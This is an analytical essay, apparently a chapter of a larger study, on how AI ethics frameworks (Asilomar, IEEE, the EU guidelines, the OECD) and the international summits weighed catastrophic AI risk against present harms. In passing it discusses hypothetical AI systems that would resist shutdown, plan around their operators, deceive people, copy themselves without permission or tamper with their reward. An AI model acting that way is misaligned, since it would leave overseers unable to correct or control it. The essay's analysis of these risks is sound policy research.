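The Future of Life Institute convened the January 2017 meeting that produced the Asilomar AI Principles. New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* reports that the institute asked attendees beforehand how people should manage AI's development, drew up a list from their answers, and had the conference work through a revised version. The final list included only principles that 90% agreed with. The discussions were often contentious, according to Gizmodo.

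The 23 Asilomar AI Principles are in three groups: research issues (1 to 5), ethics and values (6 to 18) and longer-term issues (19 to 23). The middle group covers privacy, transparency, responsibility and shared prosperity, so the document is broad, though very short. Longer-term issues make up 22% of the principles, while AGI had one of the eight chapters (12.5%) in version 1 of IEEE's guide.

Under Principle 21 of the Asilomar AI Principles, precautions against "catastrophic or existential risks" should be in line with their expected impact, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing €1 million has an expected cost of €100,000, while a 0.01% chance of losing €1 trillion has an expected cost of €100 million. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely can therefore still accept that preventing it deserves serious work. The weakness of this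 reasoning is that nobody can measure the probability, and a large enough imagined harm would justify almost any effort.

The wording of principle 19 also helped sceptics to agree. It notes the lack of consensus and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's capabilities. It makes no prediction about AGI and, unlike the word "alleged" in IEEE's second summary, gives sceptics no reason to skip the subject.

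The most contentious material survived a 90% threshold that would normally have removed it, probably mainly because people who accept an invitation from the Future of Life Institute are unlikely to find existential risk an absurd subject. The principles also won some support outside that group. In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution that supported all 23 and reprinted them in full, including the one on existential risk.

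### How the European guidelines shrank their long-term section

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members, to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. The group released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for comment that December. The draft's list of critical concerns runs from identifying people without their consent to autonomous weapons and ends with "potential longer-term concerns".

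The group gave three examples of such concerns: artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgments, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. It called them speculative and accepted that their probability might be very low, but said the harm could be very great. Asilomar's principle 21 rests on the same reasoning. The group recommended putting resources into reducing the uncertainty.

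A footnote in the European draft explains the worry about self-improvement. An AGI might build a more powerful successor, which builds another, and the values that designers carefully put into the original might not survive the process. If, for illustration, each generation had a 99% chance of passing its values on intact, the chance of them surviving 100 generations would be only about 37%. IEEE's committee had listed rapid self-improvement as a reason for a special review but, unlike the European draft, had not set out this problem.

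The group introduced the subsection with a warning that it had proved "highly controversial" among members, who had not agreed on how far these concerns were justified. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the consultation drew more than 500 commenters. She calls the inclusion of AGI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant" case of conflicting comments, and adds that the group's own members were split in much the same way.

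Organisations also gave the group differing advice. The Center for Data Innovation's *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warned against encouraging alarmists. CSER's *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, by Avin and Belfield, asked for robustness and safety to remain stand-alone requirements. The final list of seven requirements, on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, largely matches this request but combines the two as "technical robustness and safety".

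The group presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019, two weeks after IEEE released its First Edition. It kept the long-term entry, on page 35, but only as a single short paragraph. It had moved AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness into a footnote, where it said that some consider them examples of long-term concerns and many others think them unrealistic. It had also cut the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its values, and replaced the advice to invest in reducing uncertainty with a call for regular assessments. The group kept its entry on autonomous weapons, whereas IEEE had dropped its chapters on weapons and AGI.

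### Metzinger's account and the other side

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, criticized the guidelines in an op-ed, parts of which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said they ignored long-term risks, though he also thought they were the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared his disappointment and wrote that the two had worked together on text for the guidelines late in the process, without success.

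Metzinger's best-known complaint concerns "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. He and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were asked to define them, and their list included citizen scoring and research on autonomous weapons. According to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*, members from industry then pressed the group to remove the term. By their count, 23 of the 52 members came from companies and only four were experts in ethics. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, dated about three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) had already complained that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines and that industry dominated the guidelines.

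Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section on long-term risks stayed. They quote neither of them, and their article seems to be the only published source for the threat. Their statement that the section "disappeared completely" is an exaggeration, as is Metzinger's remark that the guidelines ignore long-term risks. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but argued that this was no reason for the group to ignore them.

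Neither Dignum nor Floridi appears to have answered the report directly, but Floridi defended the guidelines as a whole. In *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, he praised them as a "clear benchmark" for responsible development. He and Josh Cowls gave a general view of machine intelligence in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), which argues that a machine may do what would count as intelligent in a person without being intelligent or thinking, and that to suppose otherwise "smacks of superstition". They compared such a machine to a dishwasher, which cleans plates well but not as a person does.

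That is a reasonable objection to claims about artificial consciousness but, like Bryson and Winfield's examples, a much weaker one to the worry about control. The draft had discussed both subjects in one paragraph, which may have made it easier to reject them together. IEEE's AGI committee had kept consciousness out of its main argument.

Dignum's OECD profile, *Virginia Dignum*, lists her as a member of both the IEEE initiative and the European group. Nothing connects her to the omission of IEEE's chapter. But her membership in both shows that the two drafting communities overlapped, and a dispute in one could easily have arisen in the other.

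### What governments agreed on

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and several other countries signed up at the same time. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. None mentions AGI, superintelligence or existential risk.

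Under the OECD's 2019 principle on robustness, AI systems should work appropriately throughout their lifecycle and pose no "unreasonable safety risk", in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. A government worried about loss of control could read that concern into the wording, as readers could with the First Edition's clause on misuse. The 2019 text did not call for a way to override or shut down a system, but in 2024 the OECD revised the principle to call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This falls short of the corrigibility that IEEE's AGI committee had wanted, but it brought part of the committee's concern into an agreement between governments.

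Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, found no major difference between the two texts, except that the European one was clearer and more detailed. That judgment is fair for most subjects, but on long-term risk the European guidelines have a paragraph and a footnote, while the OECD text has nothing. The OECD text nevertheless won more political support, since the G20 leaders adopted it within weeks.

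Governments had a reason to leave AGI out. A text that dozens of countries must accept tends to contain what none of them strongly opposes, and in 2019 few governments had a position on superintelligence.

### What the reviews of guidelines counted

Three reviews of the guidelines from this period allow a wider comparison. All three include IEEE's guide.

| Review | Sample | Most common principles |
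|---|---|---|
| Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) | 84 documents | transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60), privacy (47) |
| Hagendorff (2020) | 22 documents | accountability, privacy and fairness, each in about 80% |
| Fjeld and colleagues (2020) | 36 documents | fairness (all), privacy and accountability (97% each), transparency (94%) |

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena searched the web systematically, followed links from one document to others, and sorted the principles they found into eleven groups by hand. They listed the IEEE guide as international. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center chose prominent documents from different regions and sectors and sorted their contents into eight themes. They classed the guide as a "multistakeholder" document, separate from those of governments, companies and civil society.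 The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 major guidelines issue by issue and looked for what they left out.

AGI is not one of the eleven groups or the eight themes, and none of the reviews counted how many documents mention AGI or existential risk. The method partly explains this, because grouping principles can hide long-term risk even where a document covers it. For example, a warning about superintelligence and a warning about data leaks could both count as non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm. Jobin and colleagues found that most documents understood harm as discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. The rarer harms they listed included effects on long-term social well-being, a phrase very close to the one in IEEE's First Edition.

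Hagendorff did address the subject and wrote that the guidelines do not discuss AGI. That is too strong, because his sample included the Asilomar Principles. He argued that people with a background in computer science, rather than philosophers, wrote most guidelines, and that technical experts generally find the idea of strong AI rather absurd. This explanation fits poorly with the European case, where philosophers were prominent on both sides of the dispute, and with Katja Grace's surveys, in which the typical AI researcher did not dismiss the danger. But the other two reviews are consistent with his general observation that these documents rarely discussed AGI.

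### How IEEE compares

The three tests of dilution (space, wording and what followed) put IEEE between Asilomar and the other frameworks.

| Framework | Space for long-term risk | Wording | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles, 2017 | 5 of 23 principles | names existential risk | support from California's legislature |
| IEEE versions 1 and 2, 2016–17 | a chapter of 7, then 10 pages | "increasingly dangerous", later "alleged" | no standard on the subject |
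| European draft, 2018 | a subsection with four footnotes | "speculative", but harm possibly very high | consultation and a shorter text |
| European guidelines, 2019 | a paragraph and a footnote | "unrealistic" in the view of many | a self-assessment checklist in 2020 |
| IEEE First Edition, 2019 | none | "possible negative long-term effects" | standards on nearer subjects |
| OECD principles, 2019 | none | "unreasonable safety risk" | adoption by the G20 |

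IEEE's drafts gave the control of advanced AI far more space than the other broad frameworks did, and their advice was more practical than Asilomar's five sentences. The First Edition was closer to the norm for 2019. The checklist that followed the European guidelines resembles IEEE's fail-safe standard, because it covers whether a system has a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, but not whether a capable system might work around these controls.

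These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a broad format, because different people organised and wrote each document. The group that organised Asilomar existed to work on large-scale risks, the European group had a large industry contingent, and the OECD's text needed governments' consent. The documents also differ in length and purpose, and their authors read one another's work. The European draft drew on a survey of six earlier sets of principles, including Asilomar's and IEEE's, so the agreement among later texts comes partly from copying.

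The change from the European draft to the final guidelines is more informative, because the same group produced both in the same broad format, only four months apart. The long-term section still shrank. The members now had to put their names to a final text, and some of them strongly objected to that section. A draft can include a contested passage with a warning attached, as both the European group's and IEEE's did, but a finished document usually needs an agreed position. IEEE's chapter disappeared at the same stage, which makes disagreement a more plausible cause there too. However, Metzinger complained publicly within days, and no member of IEEE's AGI committee seems to have done anything similar.

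## Research on whether the two agendas compete or can be joined

While IEEE was preparing the First Edition, researchers had begun to write about the split between AI ethics and AI safety. Four proposals for closing it appeared between 2018 and 2021, and two of their authors had worked with IEEE's initiative or the European expert group. Most of the evidence on these proposals came in 2025 and 2026.

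### Proposals for closing the gap

In a 2018 paper on reconciling the two camps, Seth Baum divided AI experts into "presentists", who wanted attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted it to go to the possibility of radically transformative AI. Baum thought the two groups had more in common with each other than with developers who pursue AI purely for its intellectual interest. He proposed that they work together to make AI research more focused on society, and expected that emphasising near-term AI would often be worthwhile because more researchers and policymakers cared about it.

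That tactic works for measures that help with both kinds of problem. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) cite Baum's related point that policies meant to protect against future catastrophes often bring benefits now, so people can support them for different reasons. But corrigibility, for example, had almost no near-term benefit in 2018, so a campaign that emphasised such benefits would have had little reason to mention it.

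In January 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped write IEEE's general principles, called for connecting near- and long-term concerns. They described "two seemingly separate communities" (quoted in Prunkl and Whittlestone, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, 2020). They wrote that near-term challenges have fairly clear players and parameters, while longer-term ones are less certain. This distinction concerns how well people understand a problem, so an engineer could support connecting the two without believing that AGI was close. It is less useful to an editor deciding how many pages to give the poorly understood problems.

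Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone took up that confusion between time and certainty. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" each bundle together four separate choices:

- whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities)
- whether to study effects on society now or far in the future (impacts)
- whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones (certainty)
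- whether to study effects of every size or mainly the largest (extremity).

Each of these is a matter of degree, and people who treat them as one can end up disputing different claims. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni dismissed the threat from superintelligence because surveyed experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. A few months later, Artificial General Intelligence Inc. made much the same objection as Etzioni to IEEE's chapter, although the chapter gave no dates.

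Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions fit IEEE's guide well, though their paper does not discuss it. The table applies the dimensions to the AGI committee's recommendation that every team make its systems corrigible.

| Dimension | Where the recommendation stood in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | much more advanced than current systems, which could not plan around an off switch |
| Impacts | from an accident within minutes to a permanent loss of control |
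| Certainty | low, since the incentive to resist came from theory and the committee cited no observed case |
| Extremity | up to a catastrophe, if the system was capable enough |

On this view, the recommendation was speculative and concerned advanced systems, but it was not only about the distant future. IEEE's heading "Future Technology Concerns" obscured that difference.

The dimensions also test for dilution more precisely than a page count does, because a recommendation can keep its name while changing its position on them. Suppose a team takes "make systems corrigible" to mean that a warehouse robot needs a reliable stop button. The advice now concerns a current system and a well-understood fault, and any engineer can accept it, but it has lost most of its relevance to catastrophic risk. IEEE's fail-safe standard is in roughly that position. Better wording could not have avoided the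 problem entirely. As Prunkl and Whittlestone concede, extremity and certainty are in tension, so work on the largest possible harms usually requires more speculation.

Charlotte Stix, who had coordinated the European Commission's expert group, and Matthijs Maas of CSER focused more on what people could do despite their disagreements than on why they disagreed. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people settle what to do without settling why. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems when the underlying dispute will not end soon. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for instance, did not need a shared theory of where rights come from. In AI, people worried about fraud and disinformation and people worried about the open development of dangerous advanced systems can both support a norm that researchers be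 careful about what they publish.

Their argument for a united front relies on three historical cases. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. Scientists united in opposing missile defences helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled bitterly in public in 2003 and may have lost influence over policy. These cases are suggestive, but three chosen examples can't show that unity or disunity caused the outcomes. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had their own reasons to sign the treaty.

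IEEE's record is also a problem for the proposal. Stix and Maas list military AI among the best subjects for this kind of agreement, and mention the Future of Life Institute's part in years of joint work on it. The institute's Richard Mallah chaired IEEE's committee on autonomous weapons, but the committee's chapter, like the one on AGI, did not appear in the First Edition. Support from both camps was not enough to get it included.

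The authors acknowledge that such an agreement may be brittle, because nobody has examined how far it extends. For example, a reliability engineer and someone worried about superintelligence could both vote for a fail-safe design standard for stopping machines, but they would disagree about what counts as a convincing test. What the standard should require depends on their reasons for supporting it, which the agreement had set aside.

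Stix and Maas warned more sharply about agreements that stay at the level of broad values. They called this a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome, because people stop debating their differences and get no concrete policy in return. The First Edition's principle on "all potential misuses and risks" comes close to such an agreement, though Stix and Maas had no particular document in mind. Someone worried about spam and someone worried about extinction could both endorse the principle without agreeing to do anything specific. IEEE did get concrete results on transparency, privacy and bias through its standards.

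*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) later tried to join the two subjects through cause and effect instead of agreement, arguing that AI's present harms could make other existential risks worse. For illustration, disinformation that destroys trust in health authorities would leave a country less able to deal with a pandemic. If this is right, IEEE's work on nearer issues also addressed catastrophic risk, and the loss of the AGI chapter matters less. But the paper doesn't estimate the size of these effects and describes itself as only a first step. Solving nearer problems such as privacy and disinformation would also leave open how to shut down an AI system that resisted.

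### The distraction argument and its mirror image

Some critics think the two concerns conflict. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that attention to future existential threats obscures the harm that present-day systems already do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cite them as an example of outright confrontation between the fields. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* took a similar position, telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, describes the editorial's writers as critics who think existential risk gets too much attention.

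The complaint is partly about money and power. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the critics' argument that people worried about existential risk have been better organised and more successful at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential jobs. As a result, in their view, regulators and funders hear about hypothetical machines instead of people denied a loan or a job by an algorithm. The critics add that those who set these priorities are mostly well-off and unlikely to suffer the present harms. Some people on the safety side dispute that the imbalance in resources exists.

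In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) ask three questions about each claimed effect of existential-risk talk: whether it is real, whether the talk caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. The argument that such talk is a distraction requires all three. One claimed effect is more hype and investment. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted the investment and also made people more worried about where AI was heading. Another claimed effect is the prominence of technology executives in the debate. They concede more on this point, since executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harms.

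The same questions apply to the claim that nearer-term issues crowded out IEEE's chapter on AGI. Those issues certainly got more space and more standards, but it is much less clear that they caused the chapter's disappearance or led readers to think less about catastrophe. If attention is so scarce that a speech about extinction takes time from a discussion of biased algorithms, then twelve chapters on other subjects also take time from the one on AGI.

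Some people on the safety side object to joining the two agendas because work on nearer problems may do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. Wallach and colleagues describe Hastings Center workshops where a few participants concerned about AGI held this view. These participants expected superintelligence to get around any safety mechanism that stood in the way of its goals, so they thought teaching ethics to today's robots would not help much. Bristow and colleagues report the blunter view that dealing only with present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

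Workshop participants replied that advanced AI would probably grow out of whatever solved nearer problems, so work on explaining the output of deep learning systems could matter for both. That reply has held up well, since today's most capable systems are built on deep learning. It supports joint work on transparency, but it does not show that a system whose output can be explained will also allow itself to be switched off.

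The fear that ethics will absorb the safety agenda and soften it is harder to find in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come nearest to stating it. They favour closer cooperation on shared problems but warn that each field could lose something by being "diluted by a forced synthesis". They also warn of superficial cooperation, in which people invoke the other side's concerns as cover without changing their own work. Both warnings apply to ethics as much as to safety, and neither is about IEEE.

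Safety researchers have also softened the message independently of ethicists. The workshop report explains the phrase "provably beneficial AI" partly by a worry that talk of safety and control would make AI sound risky and weaken support for research. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. Specialists were just as reticent when writing for other specialists, in agendas that were not published alongside chapters on privacy and law. This is good evidence against blaming IEEE's broad format for the AGI chapter's mild language.

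Some people working on AI risk now recommend starting from more concrete concerns than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the scenario with their own lives. If this is right, the AGI committee was sensible to avoid the word "extinction". But people who join a campaign over jobs may never come to care about loss of control, in which case the campaign would grow without helping to address the original concern.

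### Do warnings about one risk displace the other?

The best experiments on distraction are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

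The researchers assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies also how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

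Headlines about existential risk raised concern about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harm did not consistently fall. Its ratings on the same scale rose by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be due to chance.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so about three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the result just missed significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the difference was slightly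 positive and not significant. Distraction of this kind is therefore either absent or too small and unstable to detect reliably.

The worry about IEEE's guide is the opposite one, that nearer issues displaced attention to catastrophic risk. The design could have tested this, because one group read only about immediate risks and participants also rated existential risks. But the article's text reports effects only for the existential-risk headlines. It plots every group's ratings in the third study but doesn't test whether headlines about immediate harm lowered concern about existential risk. The data are public, so someone could run that test.

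Participants already thought existential harm was less likely than immediate harm, though about equally serious if it happened. Concern about catastrophe was therefore weaker from the start, and readers of a broad guide would probably begin with the same ranking. The two kinds of concern were also statistically distinct. This is evidence against a simple trade-off between them, but also against the hope that engineers who learn to care about bias will come to care about superintelligence without further help.

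The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstated the result when it concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the most useful distinction. It interprets the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise, agendas and regulators' attention.

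That distinction matters for IEEE because a volunteer who spends an evening on a privacy standard cannot spend it on a standard for shutdown, even if worrying about one does not reduce worry about the other. Hoes and Gilardi do not discuss IEEE, and they studied members of the public who read a few headlines, not engineers with a guide of more than 200 pages. A closer test would compare engineers who read the AGI chapter alone with engineers who read it among several chapters on nearer-term subjects.

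### How far the two fields work together

Publication records show aspects of institutions that surveys miss. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the selected papers, 44.6% were on safety, 45.9% were on ethics, and only 9.5% used keywords from both lists.

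They then mapped co-authorships, leaving out authors with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Chains of at most five co-authorships linked 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. So the two fields are farther apart than would be expected by chance, though not by a huge margin.

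The headline figure of 83.1% needs careful reading because it is higher than the rates for both safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%), so it cannot be an ordinary average of the two. The difference probably comes from how the paper treats authors with a mixed record, who make up 51% of those with at least two papers. One keyword from the other field's list was enough to count an author as mixed, so many of them may have only a slight connection to that field. Even so, the division is less clean than the paper implies by calling it a "schism", since half the regular authors belong to neither side.

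Roytburg and Miller also stress how much the links between the two fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. When the labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is normal for a network of this shape. IEEE's initiative also relied on a few such people, especially Mallah and Malo Bourgon. The study doesn't cover standards bodies or the years when IEEE wrote its guide, and co-authorship data can't show whether people read each other's work.

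### What each field writes about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that a broad definition of safety could bring people together, drawing on a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They think that tying safety to existential risk shuts out researchers with other motives, misleads the public about what the field does, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who reject predictions of existential risk. They say they do not want to diminish the study of existential risk.

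They sorted the papers by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with failures caused by noise and outliers, such as an image classifier failing on blurred pictures. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", includes papers on corrigibility and on systems that tamper with their own reward, along with the few that discuss existential risk directly.

The method explains part of that ranking. The search terms included "robust", "safe" and "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of work on noisy data. The search ended in November 2023 and mostly excluded preprints and online forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. But a standards committee would probably start from the same peer-reviewed literature, and would conclude that safety was mainly about reliability. The review does not mention this danger. An IEEE document solely on "AI safety" could have diluted the concern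 about catastrophe almost as much as one on ethics did.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then compared safety with ethics directly in a 2026 study. They collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores divided the papers into four groups.

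| Group | Engages with the other field | Combines ideas from both | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | little | little | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | little | yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | yes | yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | yes | little | 32 |

Only about one paper in sixty tried to bridge the two agendas, and even fewer were confrontational. Safety papers were more likely than ethics papers to attempt a bridge (2.14% against 1.19%), while ethics papers were over four times as likely to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%).

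The authors define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to take up the dispute, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. A paper about blurred images counts as disengaged because it has no reason to mention racial bias. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The authors' own ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement became substantial after the authors read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgments.

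Two of the findings bear closely on IEEE. First, words for catastrophic risk appeared almost exclusively in the safety papers. People who write a general guide from the ethics literature will therefore tend to leave out catastrophe unintentionally, unless people from the safety side bring it in, as they did for versions 1 and 2. Second, the two fields meet mainly over human values. About 31% of the 59 bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers dealt with robustness against errors and attacks, the topic most familiar to engineers.

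The authors don't discuss IEEE's guide, but their description of compartmentalized coexistence fits it closely. In this arrangement, which they say occurs at standards meetings among other places, each group states its priorities, nobody asks how they conflict, and the result looks united. They see advantages in this, because it lets people build a broad coalition without first resolving deep disagreements. MIRI's staff and IEEE's privacy specialists probably could not have published together in 2016 any other way.

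It also left the AGI chapter easy to remove. The law chapter did not rely on anything the AGI committee had written, and no one had asked the personal data committee what its advice would mean for a system that could plan around its operators. A guide that joined the subjects more closely would have been harder to write, and the committees might never have agreed on it. But if the accountability chapter had relied on the AGI committee's answer about who may correct a system, IEEE could not have dropped that answer without leaving a visible gap.

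## Summits, institutes and codes that had to choose between the two

From 2023, governments faced much the same choice as IEEE's editors. As they negotiated declarations, set up institutes and wrote rules for the most capable AI models, they had to decide whether to address catastrophic risk and present harms together and how much room to give each. There is no sign that any of them took their approach from IEEE, so these cases are comparisons, not effects of its guide.

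### Four summits and four declarations

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, gives each kind of risk its own paragraph. It devotes about 105 words to human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, all of which it calls "critically important", and about 180 to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse of these models or from problems controlling them.

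The signatories set out a programme of work only for frontier risk, although the two paragraphs look fairly even. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of that risk, write policies in response and support a research network. On present harms, they mostly welcomed what other bodies were already doing.

At Seoul in May 2024 the hosts widened the agenda to safety, innovation and inclusivity. Concern about catastrophic risk lost ground in the leaders' short declaration, which referred only to a "broad range of risks". But the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific than anyone had been at Bletchley, which suggests that breadth alone does not dilute the concern. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. The ministers wrote that a model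 could pose "severe risks" if it helped people make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also hoped to have proposals on where a risk becomes severe ready before the next summit.

That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and its statement contains no such thresholds. The near-final text is in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). One of its six paragraphs, on "Trust and Safety", commends the work at Bletchley and Seoul and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risks it promises to keep addressing are those to "information integrity". Human rights, gender equality, jobs and AI's energy use all get more attention. Of the four summits, Paris comes closest to what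 critics of a broad guide would predict, with nearer-term issues displacing catastrophic risk.

The New Delhi summit a year later doesn't fit that pattern. Its declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers access to AI, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk", "harm", "safety", "rights", "privacy" or "bias". Its section headed "Secure and Trusted AI" does not specify what AI should be secure against.

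| Summit | Endorsers | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | its own paragraph and the only programme of work | its own paragraph |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | severe risks from weapons and evasion of oversight | privacy, accountability, human rights |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | not mentioned | human rights, equality, jobs, environment |
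| New Delhi, 2026 | 92 countries and organisations | not mentioned | jobs and energy, mainly as matters of training and efficiency |

By 2026, both agendas had therefore given way to the goal of spreading AI itself. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a move from safety towards "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes" and attributes it to a widespread fear of being left out. This is a problem for any account in which ethics and safety are the only competitors, because a host who wants investment has reasons to play down both.

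The growing number of signatories probably also made strong wording harder to agree on, as it did for the OECD's principles. That can't be the whole explanation, because China and the United States both signed at Bletchley, where the language on catastrophe was strongest. Each summit had a different host with a different purpose, and the US government changed between Seoul and Paris.

The safety work from Seoul continued, though the summits had stopped drawing attention to it. AI companies had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and many had done so by the time of the Paris summit, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. None presented its framework there, and they showed new products instead. CSIS concludes that safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. That is right about catastrophic risk, but the Paris text does include a paragraph on trust and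 safety.

### Objections to the wider agenda

The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it thought vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, in a statement for Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more attention to security, including the use of AI to make weapons and the risks of powerful systems acting autonomously. Britain declined to sign, partly because the text did not adequately address national security. The United States also declined, but reportedly because it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

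People who work on present harms were not satisfied either. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp gave the view of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of algorithms on society. They welcomed new money for AI in the public interest and were glad that AI's environmental costs had reached international politics, but that attention had not produced the policy they wanted. They too thought governments had missed an opportunity, in their case to challenge the belief that AI models and data centres must keep getting bigger.

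Much the same happened in New Delhi. Before the summit, the Future of Life Institute (2026) called for including key voices in international efforts on biosecurity and loss of control. Afterwards, Stuart Russell, who had served on IEEE's weapons committee, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should turn them into binding law, as Free Malaysia Today (2026) reported. Amnesty International focused on present harms. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), it complained that the summit had produced no concrete commitments to stop harmful practices such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions.

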